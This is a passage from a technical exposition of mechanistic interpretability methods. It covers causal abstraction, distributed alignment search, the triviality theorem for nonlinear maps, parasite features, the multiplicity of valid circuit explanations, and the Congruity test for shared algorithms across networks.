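Rotating and then rotating back changes nothing unless there is a swap in between, so the learned map is only a choice of coordinates. Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied the method to a network trained on the task with two pairs of objects. They could not find groups of neurons that stood for the two comparisons, but they found a rotation that revealed the comparisons.

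DAS checks only the final output. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) note that DAS largely ignores how the coordinates translate into values of the algorithm's variables and treats a low loss as sufficient evidence for the abstraction.

### When two networks share an algorithm

Causal abstraction precisely defines the fifth relation in the first section. Two networks share an algorithm if that algorithm is a causal abstraction of both. The networks may differ in width, depth and coordinates because each has its own alignment map.

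A claim that two networks implement the same algorithm has to specify the algorithm's level of detail. An algorithm that only lists an output for each input, with no intermediate variables, abstracts every network with the right outputs, so at that level causal abstraction only compares outputs. The algorithm that computes $S$ is a stricter test, and adding a variable for the network's copy of $c$ would make it stricter still.

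"Sharing some algorithm" is also not an equivalence relation. If network A implements only one algorithm, network C only another, and network B both, then B shares an algorithm with each, but A and C share none. This matters in practice because Méloux and colleagues found many algorithms that align with a single small network, as the next section describes. Sun and Toneva (2026) note in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that the alignment map for a given network and algorithm is not unique either, and they compare sets of implementations instead.

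### What survives a change of coordinates

Geiger, Harding and Icard define implementation relative to a class of permitted coordinate changes. They use a small circuit to show why the choice of class matters. The circuit receives four bits, in two pairs, and computes two values. $E$ is 1 if the first two bits are equal, and $D$ is the answer to whether the bits are equal in both pairs or in neither. The circuit computes $D$ from the four bits in one step and copies it to the output, so $E$ does not affect the output.

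We can relabel the circuit's state by keeping $E$ and replacing $D$ with a bit that is 1 when $E$ and $D$ are equal. The new bit is 1 exactly when the last two inputs are equal. This relabelling is reversible, and in the new coordinates the circuit computes two comparisons and then compares them, as the two-step algorithm does. But setting the first comparison to 1 in these coordinates means rewriting the rule for $D$ in the original circuit so that it depends only on the last two inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard leave open whether such a circuit should count as an implementation of the algorithm.

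John Wentworth asks in *Coordinate-Free Interpretability Theory* what a researcher could still find in a network if every smooth, reversible change of coordinates were allowed at every layer. Near any one point, the researcher could find only the rank of each layer's matrix of derivatives. A smooth layer is approximately linear there, and suitable coordinates on both sides can turn this matrix into any other matrix of the same size and rank. The rank is still informative. If a layer maps 512 numbers to 512 numbers and has rank 22 everywhere, its output depends on only 22 numbers computed from its input, whatever the coordinates.

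A few more properties are preserved when functions are compared over the whole space. Wentworth first considers functions from the set {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} to itself that take only two values. If one function sends three inputs to one value and two to the other, no relabelling can turn it into a function that splits the inputs four to one. For smooth functions, the topology of each group of inputs with the same output is preserved, but its size is not. For example, the set of activations that a layer sends to zero might be a line, a circle or two separate circles, and no smooth reversible map can turn one of these into another.

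Wentworth doubts that low-dimensional summaries and topology are enough for interpretability. He guesses that the summaries would account for a bit less than half of it and that topology would add a small amount. Sparsity, for example, would be uninformative, because any network can be made sparse by some choice of coordinates. A commenter objects that ReLU already makes the neurons a privileged basis. Wentworth replies that this no longer holds once nonlinear coordinate changes are allowed. He would instead restrict the allowed changes, preferably by excluding coordinates that shift a lot when the weights change slightly.

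### The triviality theorem

The situation is worse if the coordinate changes only have to be reversible, not smooth. When a layer sends every input to a different activation vector, all of Wentworth's groups have size one, and nothing distinguishes the layer from any other layer of this kind. Sutter and colleagues prove the corresponding result for causal abstraction. Under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task abstracts any network that solves the task, provided that interventions use only values that real inputs can produce. The assumptions are:

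- The inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No two inputs have the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation vector that makes the network give it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The addition network above violates the second assumption, which is why we could rule out an algorithm for it. Large networks discard less information. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights satisfy the assumption with probability 1, if we ignore rounding.

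The proof constructs an alignment map one layer at a time.

1. Choose new coordinates in which every single coordinate has a different value for each activation vector the network can reach. This is possible because there are only countably many such vectors but uncountably many real numbers. Each coordinate now identifies the whole input.
2. Assign one coordinate to each variable of the algorithm and leave the rest unassigned.
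3. Consider an interchange. It produces a mixture, with one coordinate from the source and the others from the base. The mixture identifies both inputs, so it determines what the algorithm would answer.
4. Most mixtures never occur in normal operation, so the inverse map can send them wherever we like. Send each one to an unused activation vector that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The third assumption guarantees that such vectors exist, and there are enough of them for the map to remain reversible.

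The map carries out the whole algorithm in step 4, and the network only has to read out the answer that the map has looked up. The theorem thus shows that a perfect IIA means little without limits on the map, but it does not show that anyone could learn such a map from data. Sutter and colleagues compare the construction to extreme overfitting.

### Experiments with nonlinear maps

To see what can be learned, Sutter and colleagues repeated DAS with reversible neural networks in place of the rotation. In their first task, an MLP with three layers of 16 neurons again compared two pairs of objects, now with four numbers per object, and its accuracy was over 99%. With rotations, the IIA for the two-step algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, which suggests that the comparisons are no longer available there. With the nonlinear maps, the IIA was almost perfect in every layer, and it exceeded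 80% even for networks with random weights.

The exception was an algorithm that copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step. Its IIA stayed near 50%, about the level of guessing, with every kind of map. When the researchers trained the nonlinear map on only 1,000 interventions, it reached over 99% on those same interventions, but with 1.28 million it did not exceed 55%. The map therefore seems to have been too small to memorise that many cases, so in practice its limited capacity excludes some algorithms that the theorem allows.

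The most informative test used networks whose algorithm was known. If $P$, $Q$ and $R$ are three comparisons between pairs of objects, the formulas ($P$ AND $Q$) OR ($Q$ AND $R$) and $Q$ AND ($P$ OR $R$) always have the same truth value but different intermediate values. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use the first formula's intermediate values in its second layer and another to use the second formula's.

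| Network trained to use | IIA for ($P$ AND $Q$) OR ($Q$ AND $R$), rotation | IIA for $Q$ AND ($P$ OR $R$), rotation | IIA for either, nonlinear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| ($P$ AND $Q$) OR ($Q$ AND $R$) | about 100% | about 75% | close to 100% |
| $Q$ AND ($P$ OR $R$) | about 65% | about 100% | about 100% |

Rotations identified the correct algorithm in both cases, while nonlinear maps could not distinguish the two algorithms. However, the training had stored the values in fixed groups of neurons, where they are easy to locate with a rotation, and ordinary training may not do this.

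The language-model experiments tested open Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the first or the second of the two names was repeated. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet nonlinear maps reached an IIA of about 100% at every model size even when the weights were random and the model could not do the task.

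Sutter and colleagues also tested the largest model at checkpoints during training. The model began to solve the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer nonlinear map had nearly perfect IIA at every checkpoint, while maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only as training went on. The IIA of rotations rose roughly with the model's accuracy but was sometimes higher, so even a rotation may learn part of the task.

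The test sentences were new, but the map had been trained on the names in them. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for training and testing, they found no map that worked for the random model. For the trained model, the nonlinear map was still perfect and the rotation did reasonably well. The random model's perfect score therefore probably came from a map that had memorised particular names.

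### Dormant pathways and parasite features

One remedy is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues recommend this when there is reason to believe the network encodes the relevant variables linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents nonlinearly, although Csordás and colleagues had found small recurrent networks that store sequences of symbols in a clearly nonlinear way. Researchers also disagree about what counts as linear. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which Sutter and colleagues list as a nonlinear representation, whereas Geiger, Harding and Icard treat such cases as multidimensional linear features.

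Linear maps have their own problem, which Makelov, Lange and colleagues described in 2024 as an interpretability illusion. Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first is 1 for singular subjects and −1 for plural ones, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second would change the verb if it were active, but it is 0 on all normal inputs, so neither neuron normally affects the verb. With a plural base, (−1, 0), and a singular source, (1, 0), replacing the base's component along the diagonal (1, 1) with the source's gives (0, 1). The intervention has used the first neuron's information to activate a normally dormant pathway through the second, and the verb changes as if the network had stored number along the diagonal.

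Makelov and colleagues considered such a subspace unfaithful because part of it lies in directions that the rest of the network ignores. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied that genuine representations can have this property too. The addition network supports them. Its output ignores any change that raises $S$ and lowers $c$ by the same amount, and the direction for $S$ lies at 45 degrees to that ignored direction. Replacing $S$ thus moves the activations partly along a direction without effect, although the network implements the algorithm by construction. (Geiger was an author on both sides of the dispute.)

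Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, argue that the underlying problem is broader than dormant pathways. Swapping one coordinate of an invertible linear map changes the base activation $h_b$ to

$$h_b + u\,w^{\top}(h_s - h_b), \qquad w^{\top}u = 1,$$

where $h_s$ is the source activation. The vector $w$ determines what the intervention reads from the two inputs and $u$ determines where it writes the difference. A general linear map can read along one direction and write mostly along another. In the example with two neurons, $w = (1, 0)$ and $u = (1, m)$ satisfy the condition for any $m$, so the swap can change the second neuron by as much as we like. For a rotation, $u$ and $w$ are the same unit vector, and the second neuron can change by at most 1.

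A parasite feature connects in this way two directions that the network itself does not connect. One direction separates the inputs by some property and the other steers the output, and both may be active in normal operation. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can always link them if the inputs cluster tightly enough along the first direction, compared with how far they lie, along the second, from the point where the output switches. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations.

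They tested this on the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with a rule not found in English, which requires a singular verb after "man" and a plural verb after "woman". Interchanges using only a rotation had some effect, but those using a rotation followed by a linear map of only two coordinates had a strong effect in many layers. In a plot of the output against those two coordinates, gender varied along one diagonal and the verb along the other. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, the two directions coincided.

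The second, more realistic task was two-digit addition, which Llama 3.1 8B does with 99.1% accuracy. A 2025 interpretability benchmark had included the hypothesis that models use a variable for carrying the one. If so, replacing the variable's value during 27 + 64 with its value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map did. The variable had the same crossed geometry as the gender rule, and a similar map could use the carry information to change answers by amounts other than 10.

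Ablation supported the suspicion that the model does not rely on this subspace. Removing it lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random subspaces of the same size left accuracy at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points. The small extra loss may mean that the subspace contributes something, and Sutter, Yao and colleagues point out that models can compensate for missing components. Llama may also have a real carry variable elsewhere, but the high IIA was not enough to establish that this subspace contains one.

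### Further conditions on the map

Researchers can report how IIA grows with the complexity of the map instead of fixing one class of maps. Interpretability researchers had the same debate about probes, which are small models trained to predict a property from a network's activations. Complex probes can memorise the answers, and proposed remedies include measuring the length of the probe's description and testing the probe on arbitrary labels. Sutter, Minder and colleagues see no principled way to trade off accuracy against complexity. The Pythia results suggest that the full curve is still worth reporting, because the complexity needed for perfect IIA fell as the model learned the task.

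Another condition is that the map must work on new kinds of input. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that which maps to permit is best studied together with generalisation and prediction, since an explanation should let us predict what a system will do in other circumstances. The test with separate names excluded the random language model. The parasite features passed the weaker test of ordinary held-out examples. The directions they exploit are real properties of the network, so these directions can be as stable across inputs as a genuine feature.

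A stricter standard would require the algorithm to account for all of a layer's activations, including the coordinates not assigned to any of its variables. The proof of the triviality theorem would then fail, because it needs a spare coordinate in every layer to carry information that the assigned coordinates lose in a swap. In the addition network, the spare coordinate is the copy of $c$, and adding one variable to the algorithm would cover it. A language model's residual stream contains information about many things besides the task under study, so a complete account of it is not yet feasible. Ablation is a weaker test that checks whether the network needs the subspace assigned to the algorithm's variables.

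## How many explanations fit one small network

The triviality theorem depends on alignment maps far more flexible than researchers would normally choose. Méloux and colleagues tested whether the field's usual criteria lead to a single explanation. They trained MLPs small enough to test every candidate explanation, rather than relying on a search method to find a good one.

An explanation in their sense has two parts, an algorithm (the "what") and its location in the network (the "where"). Researchers can look for these in either order. In "where-then-what", they first find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then work out what the circuit does. In "what-then-where", they start from a written-out algorithm and look for a part of the network that carries it out, as in distributed alignment search.

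### Four searches on an XOR network

The main example is the XOR network from the first section, which has two hidden layers of three neurons. It has 18 connections between neurons, so there are $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ ways to choose which to keep. The first two searches are where-then-what, and the last two are what-then-where.

1. Find the circuits. Cut part of the network, run what is left and compare its answers with those of the whole network. A circuit is perfect if its circuit error is zero. There were 85 perfect circuits.
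2. Interpret each circuit. Label every neuron's activations as 0 or 1, and give each neuron a logic gate that computes its label from the labels of the neurons feeding it. The interpretation is valid if labels and gates agree throughout the circuit, a criterion called mapping consistency. The perfect circuits had 535.8 valid interpretations each on average.
3. Propose algorithms. Write down different combinations of gates that compute XOR. A candidate passes if the fourth search finds at least one perfect alignment map for it.
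4. Locate each algorithm. Try the possible alignment maps and measure the IIA of each. For two candidate algorithms, this search found 159 perfect maps that were also minimal, meaning that they contained no smaller perfect map.

The first strategy alone therefore produced about 45,500 combinations of a circuit and an interpretation. Every search found more than one answer.

### Wider networks and harder training

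Méloux and colleagues varied the architecture and the training to check whether a network this small was a special case. As the hidden layers widened over the range they tested, one median count of valid explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 and another from 8 to 3,700.

Several explanations still fitted when the researchers trained one network on several logic gates at once, even though the network then had fewer neurons to spare for each gate. Longer training and noise did not remove the ambiguity either. The researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a digit classifier, so the problem is not confined to Boolean functions. Nobody can enumerate every circuit in a full-size network to see how far the problem extends.

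*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, examines the conditions under which equivalent circuits appear, again in small MLPs trained on Boolean tasks. It confirms the effect of width. L1 regularisation, which penalises the absolute size of the weights, and orthogonalisation were both meant to make the networks sparser, but they correlated only weakly with having a unique circuit.

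Task complexity was a much better predictor. On simpler tasks, the networks collapsed to one causal pathway but had more redundant circuits for it. A raw count of circuits would therefore not show the drop in distinct pathways.

### Copies, inverted labels and different algorithms

How worrying the large counts are depends on what differs between the explanations. Some differ only in where they place the algorithm in the network. For example, if a network carries out the same steps in two groups of neurons, each group can be a perfect circuit, and both circuits have the same interpretation. Adding an idle connection to a perfect circuit can also produce another perfect circuit.

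Other explanations differ only in which state of a neuron they label 1. Suppose a neuron is active whenever $x$ OR $y$ is true. It is an OR gate if we label its active state 1, and a NOR gate if we label that state 0. Switching from OR to NOR also changes the next gate, which takes this neuron as its first input, from "first AND NOT second" to "NOT first AND NOT second". Any network that implements one version also implements the other.

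Inverting labels accounts for only part of the total. With six hidden neurons, it turns one interpretation into at most $2^6 = 64$ versions. Even if the average of 535.8 includes every inverted version, merging them leaves an average of more than eight interpretations per circuit.

Two explanations can also differ only in how a gate handles a combination of values that never occurs. In the procedure ($x$ OR $y$) AND NOT ($x$ AND $y$), the first intermediate value is never 0 while the second is 1, so replacing the last gate, AND NOT, with XOR gives the same result on all four inputs. An interchange intervention distinguishes the two versions. If we run $x = 1$, $y = 1$ but take the value of $x$ OR $y$ from the input $x = 0$, $y = 0$, the intermediate values become 0 and 1. AND NOT then returns 0, while XOR returns 1.

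The remaining explanations are incompatible, like the two XOR procedures in the first section, which no relabelling can reconcile.

A coarser equivalence relation would merge most of what Méloux and colleagues counted. If we count algorithms and ignore their locations, the 159 alignment maps reduce to two. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva propose treating two interpretations as equivalent if the same networks implement both, which would merge inverted labels too. We can't tell from the published totals how many of the 45,500 combinations would remain distinct after both steps, because a circuit can also contain the same algorithm in several arrangements of its neurons. But some would, since Méloux and colleagues report incompatible explanations at every stage, even under the causal test.

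The right relation also depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know which algorithm a network uses can merge the copies, but removing that algorithm from the network requires finding all of them.

### A network with two copies of one bit

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper from the same research group, describes a network small enough to check by hand. Two hidden nodes, $A$ and $B$, each copy the input bit $X$, and the output is $A$ OR $B$. The candidate circuits are $A$ alone, $B$ alone, both nodes, and neither node. Nodes outside the circuit are fixed at 0, and intervening on them does not change the circuit's output.

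| | $X=0$ | $X=1$ | $X=0$, set $A$ to 1 | $X=0$, set $B$ to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $A$ and $B$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $A$ only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $B$ only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two columns show the normal inputs, on which three circuits are perfect. Choosing the smallest of these leaves a tie between $A$ and $B$. Exchanging the two nodes leaves the network unchanged, so only a preference that already treats them differently can break the tie. The last two columns add interventions, and only the circuit with both nodes predicts their results. Setting $A$ to 1 while $X$ is 0 is an interchange intervention, because $A$ is 1 on the other input.

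The paper calls this overdetermination, meaning that the network's output has several causes, each sufficient by itself. It distinguishes this from underspecification, in which the data are too limited to decide between explanations, as when many different probes predict a property equally well. Restricting the permitted explanations, for instance to simple ones, mainly helps with underspecification, while overdetermination needs more varied interventions.

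### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could change what they expect from an explanation. Several explanations may serve equally well for predicting or controlling a network, but incompatible explanations are a problem if the goal is to understand it. They also say the ambiguity may be permanent, because in some sciences several valid theories of the same phenomenon coexist.

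The network with two copies shows that an explanation can predict behaviour without being enough to control it. The circuit with only $A$ correctly predicts every normal output, but an engineer who relied on it and removed $A$ to switch the behaviour off would see no change, because $B$ would still produce the behaviour. Language models can compensate for removed components in a similar way, which McGrath and colleagues named the hydra effect in 2023. A pragmatist who cares about control therefore has a reason to reject some of the competing explanations. The versions with inverted labels would all remain, and the engineer could use any of them for this purpose.

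The opposite, realist view is that a network implements one particular algorithm and that interpretability should find it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does not reject this view, but points out that it also requires identifiability, because realists need evidence that singles out the true algorithm.

Researchers can try to reduce the number of explanations by adding criteria. The obvious one is sparsity, a preference for the smallest circuit or the simplest algorithm, as in other sciences. In the enumeration experiments, many incompatible circuits remained even after selecting for both accuracy and minimal size. The weak correlations in the workshop paper also suggest that sparsity is not enough, although they concern networks trained to be sparse, not sparse explanations of an existing network.

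Stricter causal tests are more promising but have had mixed results. In the network with two copies, two added interventions settled the question. In the XOR network, all 159 maps had already passed a causal test with a perfect score. Because the test scores each explanation separately, two incompatible explanations can both have a high IIA. However, when Sutter and colleagues trained networks to use one of two equivalent formulas, alignment maps limited to rotations identified the right one, so causal tests can distinguish algorithms in favourable cases. In large networks, the redundant pathways may vary with the input, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would separate them.

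The third proposal is to require several kinds of evidence, such as circuit error, interchange interventions and predictions about new inputs. This helps only if the wrong explanations fail at least one test. Tests that depend on the same information add little. For example, in the network with two copies, the three circuits would stay tied after any number of further runs on normal inputs.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

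*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of comparisons. Interpretability methods can similarly return plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The paper proposes treating an explanation as an estimate, with a stated target and uncertainty.

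A researcher first chooses three things: a distribution $\mu$ of questions about the network, a class $\mathcal{E}$ of permitted explanations and a measure $D$ of the error in an answer. The questions may concern normal runs or interventions. The error of an explanation $e$ is then

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\big].$$

Circuit error and IIA are both special cases. For IIA, the questions are interchange interventions, $D$ is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, and the accuracy equals $1 - L_\mu$. Identifiability then means that a single explanation in $\mathcal{E}$ has the lowest error, up to agreed symmetries. If several tie, the paper recommends reporting all of them. For the two copies, tested only on normal inputs, the report would be that either node suffices.

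When at least one explanation is perfect, adding questions can shrink the set of perfect explanations but never enlarge it. Narrowing $\mathcal{E}$ can also produce a unique answer, but then the uniqueness comes partly from an assumption. For example, a researcher who tests two algorithms and finds that one fits has not ruled out the untested algorithms.

The paper also proposes a significance test against random computation. The researcher applies the same method to $B$ copies of the network with randomised weights and computes

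$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as well}}{B+1}.$$

With 20 copies, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048. In one test, the researchers trained probes to read the sentiment of film reviews from BERT, an early language model from Google. The probes did better than chance at every layer, but no layer had a significant advantage over 100 randomised copies of BERT, because the words carry much of the information and some of it survives random layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers had one. The test can expose an explanation that would fit almost any network, but it can't distinguish between two explanations that fit the trained network equally well and the random ones badly.

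In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) recommend using the bootstrap to measure uncertainty about a circuit. The researcher resamples the original dataset with replacement at least 100 times, extracts a circuit from each new dataset, and compares the circuits in pairs using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average index is at least 0.8. Two circuits of ten connections each would have to share nine to reach that level. Across three language models and three tasks, their own circuits averaged 0.561.

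They caution that unstable circuits do not prove non-identifiability. Instability may come from small samples or approximations in the method, which researchers could reduce, whereas a non-identifiable circuit would remain so with unlimited data. Stability doesn't prove uniqueness either. A method that always checked $A$ before $B$ and stopped at the first perfect circuit would return $A$ on every resampled dataset, with a Jaccard index of 1. A better test is to search for a different circuit that works as well. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports finding such circuits in language models, with little structure in common.

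## Testing for a shared algorithm without writing it down

Causal abstraction can only confirm an algorithm that somebody has already written down. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva try to determine whether two networks share an algorithm without first identifying it. If this works, researchers could interpret a small model and apply the result to a large one, or study a hard task through a simpler one that the model solves in the same way.

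### Comparing sets of implementations

Under their principle, two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of either one also implements the other. The versions of an algorithm that differ only in which state of a neuron they label 1 pass this test. The two XOR procedures fail it because no rule converts the first procedure's intermediate values into the second's, so a network whose hidden neurons hold only the first procedure's values does not implement the second.

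Comparing sets of implementations accounts for the many-to-many relation that Méloux and colleagues found between circuits and algorithms. When many circuits implement one algorithm, they all belong to that algorithm's set. When one circuit fits two incompatible algorithms, it belongs to both sets, but the algorithms are equivalent only if the sets are identical. Equality of sets is also transitive, whereas "sharing some algorithm" is not.

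As with causal abstraction, the level of detail has to be fixed first. Sun and Toneva prove that the relation otherwise reduces to comparing outputs. The alignment maps also have to be restricted, for much the same reason as in the triviality theorem. Without restrictions, a reversible map can translate between any two circuits that have the same outputs and each have an unused variable.

### The Congruity algorithm

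Nobody can list every implementation of an unknown algorithm, so Sun and Toneva sample some. Their procedure, Congruity, takes two models and a number of rounds $n$, and starts a counter $s$ at 0. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw two variants of the first model, $h_1$ and $h_1^*$, by altering components that do not affect its behaviour on the task.
2. Draw two variants of the second model, $h_2$ and $h_2^*$, in the same way.
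3. Add 1 to $s$ if the representations of $h_1$ are at least as close to those of $h_1^*$ as to those of $h_2$.
4. Add 1 to $s$ if the representations of $h_2$ are at least as close to those of $h_2^*$ as to those of $h_1$.

After the last round, the procedure returns

$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|.$$

The first two steps assume that altering an irrelevant component leaves the algorithm intact, so each variant is another implementation of it. If both models' variants come from the same distribution, $h_1^*$ and $h_2$ are interchangeable, and each comparison succeeds with probability 1/2. If the two models' variants are far apart, both comparisons always succeed.

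| First comparison succeeds | Second comparison succeeds | $s/n$ | Congruity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 70% | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 100% | 100% | 2 | 0 |
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

The last row shows a weakness of the score. Suppose the first model's variants form a tight cluster and the second model's variants surround it at a distance of 1. In a space with many dimensions, two random points on a sphere of radius 1 are about 1.41 apart, so the second model's variants are closer to the first model than to each other. The first comparison then always succeeds and the second always fails, which gives a congruity of 1 even though the two families are easy to tell apart. Reporting the two percentages separately would reveal the difference.

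Closeness in steps 3 and 4 means linear predictability. Let $H_1$ and $H_2$ hold the activations of all layers of two models on the same inputs. The distance between their representations $R_1$ and $R_2$ is

$$d_{\text{repr}}(R_1,R_2) = \max\Big(\inf_{\lVert A\rVert\le 1}\lVert AH_1-H_2\rVert,\ \inf_{\lVert B\rVert\le 1}\lVert H_1-BH_2\rVert\Big),$$

where the matrices $A$ and $B$ may not lengthen any vector. Taking the worse of the two directions avoids the lopsidedness of ordinary regression, and rotating a layer's activations costs nothing. Rescaling a ReLU layer does have a cost, although it is a weight symmetry too.

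A linear measure can also miss information that two models store in different nonlinear forms. Sun and Toneva justify the linear measure with the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode concepts as directions in activation space. They note that a more flexible measure could replace the linear one.

### Finding components to alter

Congruity requires knowing which components can change without affecting the task, though it does not require an interpretation. Sun and Toneva answer the objection that finding a smallest circuit is computationally intractable by pointing out that they only need components that are individually unimportant. Existing methods can score all components with a number of runs that does not grow with the model's size.

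Components that are unimportant individually can matter together, like the two copies of one bit in the previous section, so researchers need to check that each variant still performs the task.

The choice of alterations also determines how detailed the comparison is. Altering only components that do not affect the task requires a close match between models. Also allowing changes inside the circuit would count more networks as implementing the same algorithm, so two models could be congruent under one choice of alterations but not under another.

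### Interpretive distance and compression

The theory behind Congruity measures how far apart two sets of implementations are. It fixes an architecture and lets $\mathcal F_1$ and $\mathcal F_2$ be the sets of its circuits that implement interpretations $A_1$ and $A_2$. The distance $d(F,G)$ between two circuits compares their activations on the task. The distance between the interpretations is then the Hausdorff distance between the sets,

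$$d_{\text{interp}}(A_1,A_2) = \max\Big(\sup_{F\in\mathcal F_1}\inf_{G\in\mathcal F_2} d(F,G),\ \sup_{G\in\mathcal F_2}\inf_{F\in\mathcal F_1} d(F,G)\Big).$$

To compute the Hausdorff distance between two sets of circuits, we measure the distance from each circuit to the nearest member of the other set and take the largest of these distances. For example, let the sets be {0, 1} and {0, 3} on a number line. Both sets contain 0, the 1 is 1 away from the nearest member of the other set, and the 3 is 2 away, so the Hausdorff distance is 2.

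Two interpretations are $\varepsilon$-approximately equivalent if this distance is below $\varepsilon$. This relation is not transitive, but chaining equivalences at most adds their errors.

Interpretive compression, written $\kappa$, is the largest distance between any two implementations of the same interpretation. In the example, the compressions are 1 and 3. An interpretation that specifies every detail of a circuit has only one implementation, so its compression is 0. An interpretation that specifies only the output has the largest compression, because every circuit with the right outputs implements it.

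### Bounds from representation similarity

Sun and Toneva use the similarity of two models' representations to bound the distance between their interpretations from above and below. The upper bound is

$$d_{\text{interp}}(A_1,A_2) \le \kappa_1+\kappa_2+2\omega+d_{\text{repr}}(R_1,R_2)+\delta_1+\delta_2+\Delta.$$

In words, two interpretations must be close if each has low compression and the models have similar representations and outputs. The other terms measure approximation errors:

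- $\Delta$ limits how much the two models' outputs differ on the task.
- $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ limit the error when a linear map predicts a model's output from any one of its layers, or that layer from the output.
- $\omega$ limits the error in recovering the measured part of a circuit's activations from its representations.

The upper bound also requires that the first model's architecture can implement $A_2$ with representations of similar quality, and that similar representations imply similar circuit activations.

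The lower bound is

$$d_{\text{interp}}(A_1,A_2) \ge \frac{d_{\text{repr}}(R_1,R_2)-(\delta_1+\delta_2+\Delta)}{\mathrm{Lip}(\rho_1)+1}.$$

Here $\rho_1$ is the map from the first model's circuit to its representations, and its Lipschitz constant $\mathrm{Lip}(\rho_1)$ limits how much a small change in the circuit can affect those representations. The bound is meant to show that models with very different representations cannot have nearly equivalent interpretations, unless the approximation errors explain the difference.

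However, a lemma in the same paper proves, under the same assumptions, that $d_{\text{repr}}(R_1,R_2)\le\delta_1+\delta_2+\Delta$. The numerator of the lower bound is therefore never positive, so the bound adds nothing to the fact that distances cannot be negative. This happens because of the assumption about $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$. If a linear map can predict every layer from the output, two models with similar outputs must also have similar layers. Real hidden layers hold much information that the output does not contain, so the error terms $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ would be large.

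The upper bound is valid but loose. Even for two identical interpretations, the bound is at least twice their compression. For the sets {0, 1} and {0, 3}, the same argument gives a bound of 1 + 3 + 0 = 4, using the two 0s as the closest pair, while the true distance is 2. The two bounds therefore do not establish Sun and Toneva's claim that representation similarity is necessary and sufficient for interpretive equivalence.

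A third result concerns Congruity itself. Let $p$ be the probability that the first comparison succeeds, and let $R_1$, $R_1^*$ and $R_2$ be the representations of $h_1$, $h_1^*$ and $h_2$. Then

$$p \ge 1 - \Pr\big[d_{\text{repr}}(R_1,R_1^*) > \kappa_1+\varepsilon\big] - \Pr\big[d_{\text{repr}}(R_1,R_2) < d_{\text{interp}}(A_1,A_2)-\varepsilon\big].$$

The proof needs $\kappa_1+\varepsilon\le d_{\text{interp}}(A_1,A_2)-\varepsilon$, a condition missing from the published theorem. Without it, a large enough $\varepsilon$ would make both probabilities zero, so $p$ would always be 1, even when both models have the same set of implementations and $p$ should be 1/2. With the condition added, the result covers interpretations further apart than the compression of $A_1$. If the representations reflect that gap, the comparison nearly always succeeds. When this holds in both directions, Congruity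 is close to 0. The result does not guarantee that a high score means equivalence.

### Six algorithms for detecting permutations

The evidence for Congruity thus comes mainly from experiments. The first used a task with known algorithms, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for it. Four sort the list and then check it in different ways, such as testing whether all the gaps between neighbours are equal or whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates, one of them by replacing each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list and then checking for repeats.

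With three numbers instead of ten, the list 3, 1, 2 sorts to 1, 2, 3, whose gaps are both 1. Replacing each number in the original list with the count of numbers smaller than it gives 2, 0, 1, which has no repeats, so both methods accept the list. The list 1, 2, 2 has gaps of 1 and 0, and its counts are 0, 1, 1, so both methods reject it.

They wrote each algorithm in RASP, a small programming language whose instructions correspond to transformer operations, and compiled it into a transformer. For each algorithm, they trained 100 other transformers to respond to interventions as the compiled one does. These variants had 2 to 6 layers, 2 to 8 attention heads and 32 to 2,048 numbers per token in the residual stream. All 600 variants were at least 96% accurate.

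Congruity was high when both models implemented the same algorithm. This is weak evidence, because the variants on both sides came from the same pool of 100, so by symmetry each comparison is equally likely to go either way, whatever similarity measure we use. A harder test would compare two separately written programs for one algorithm.

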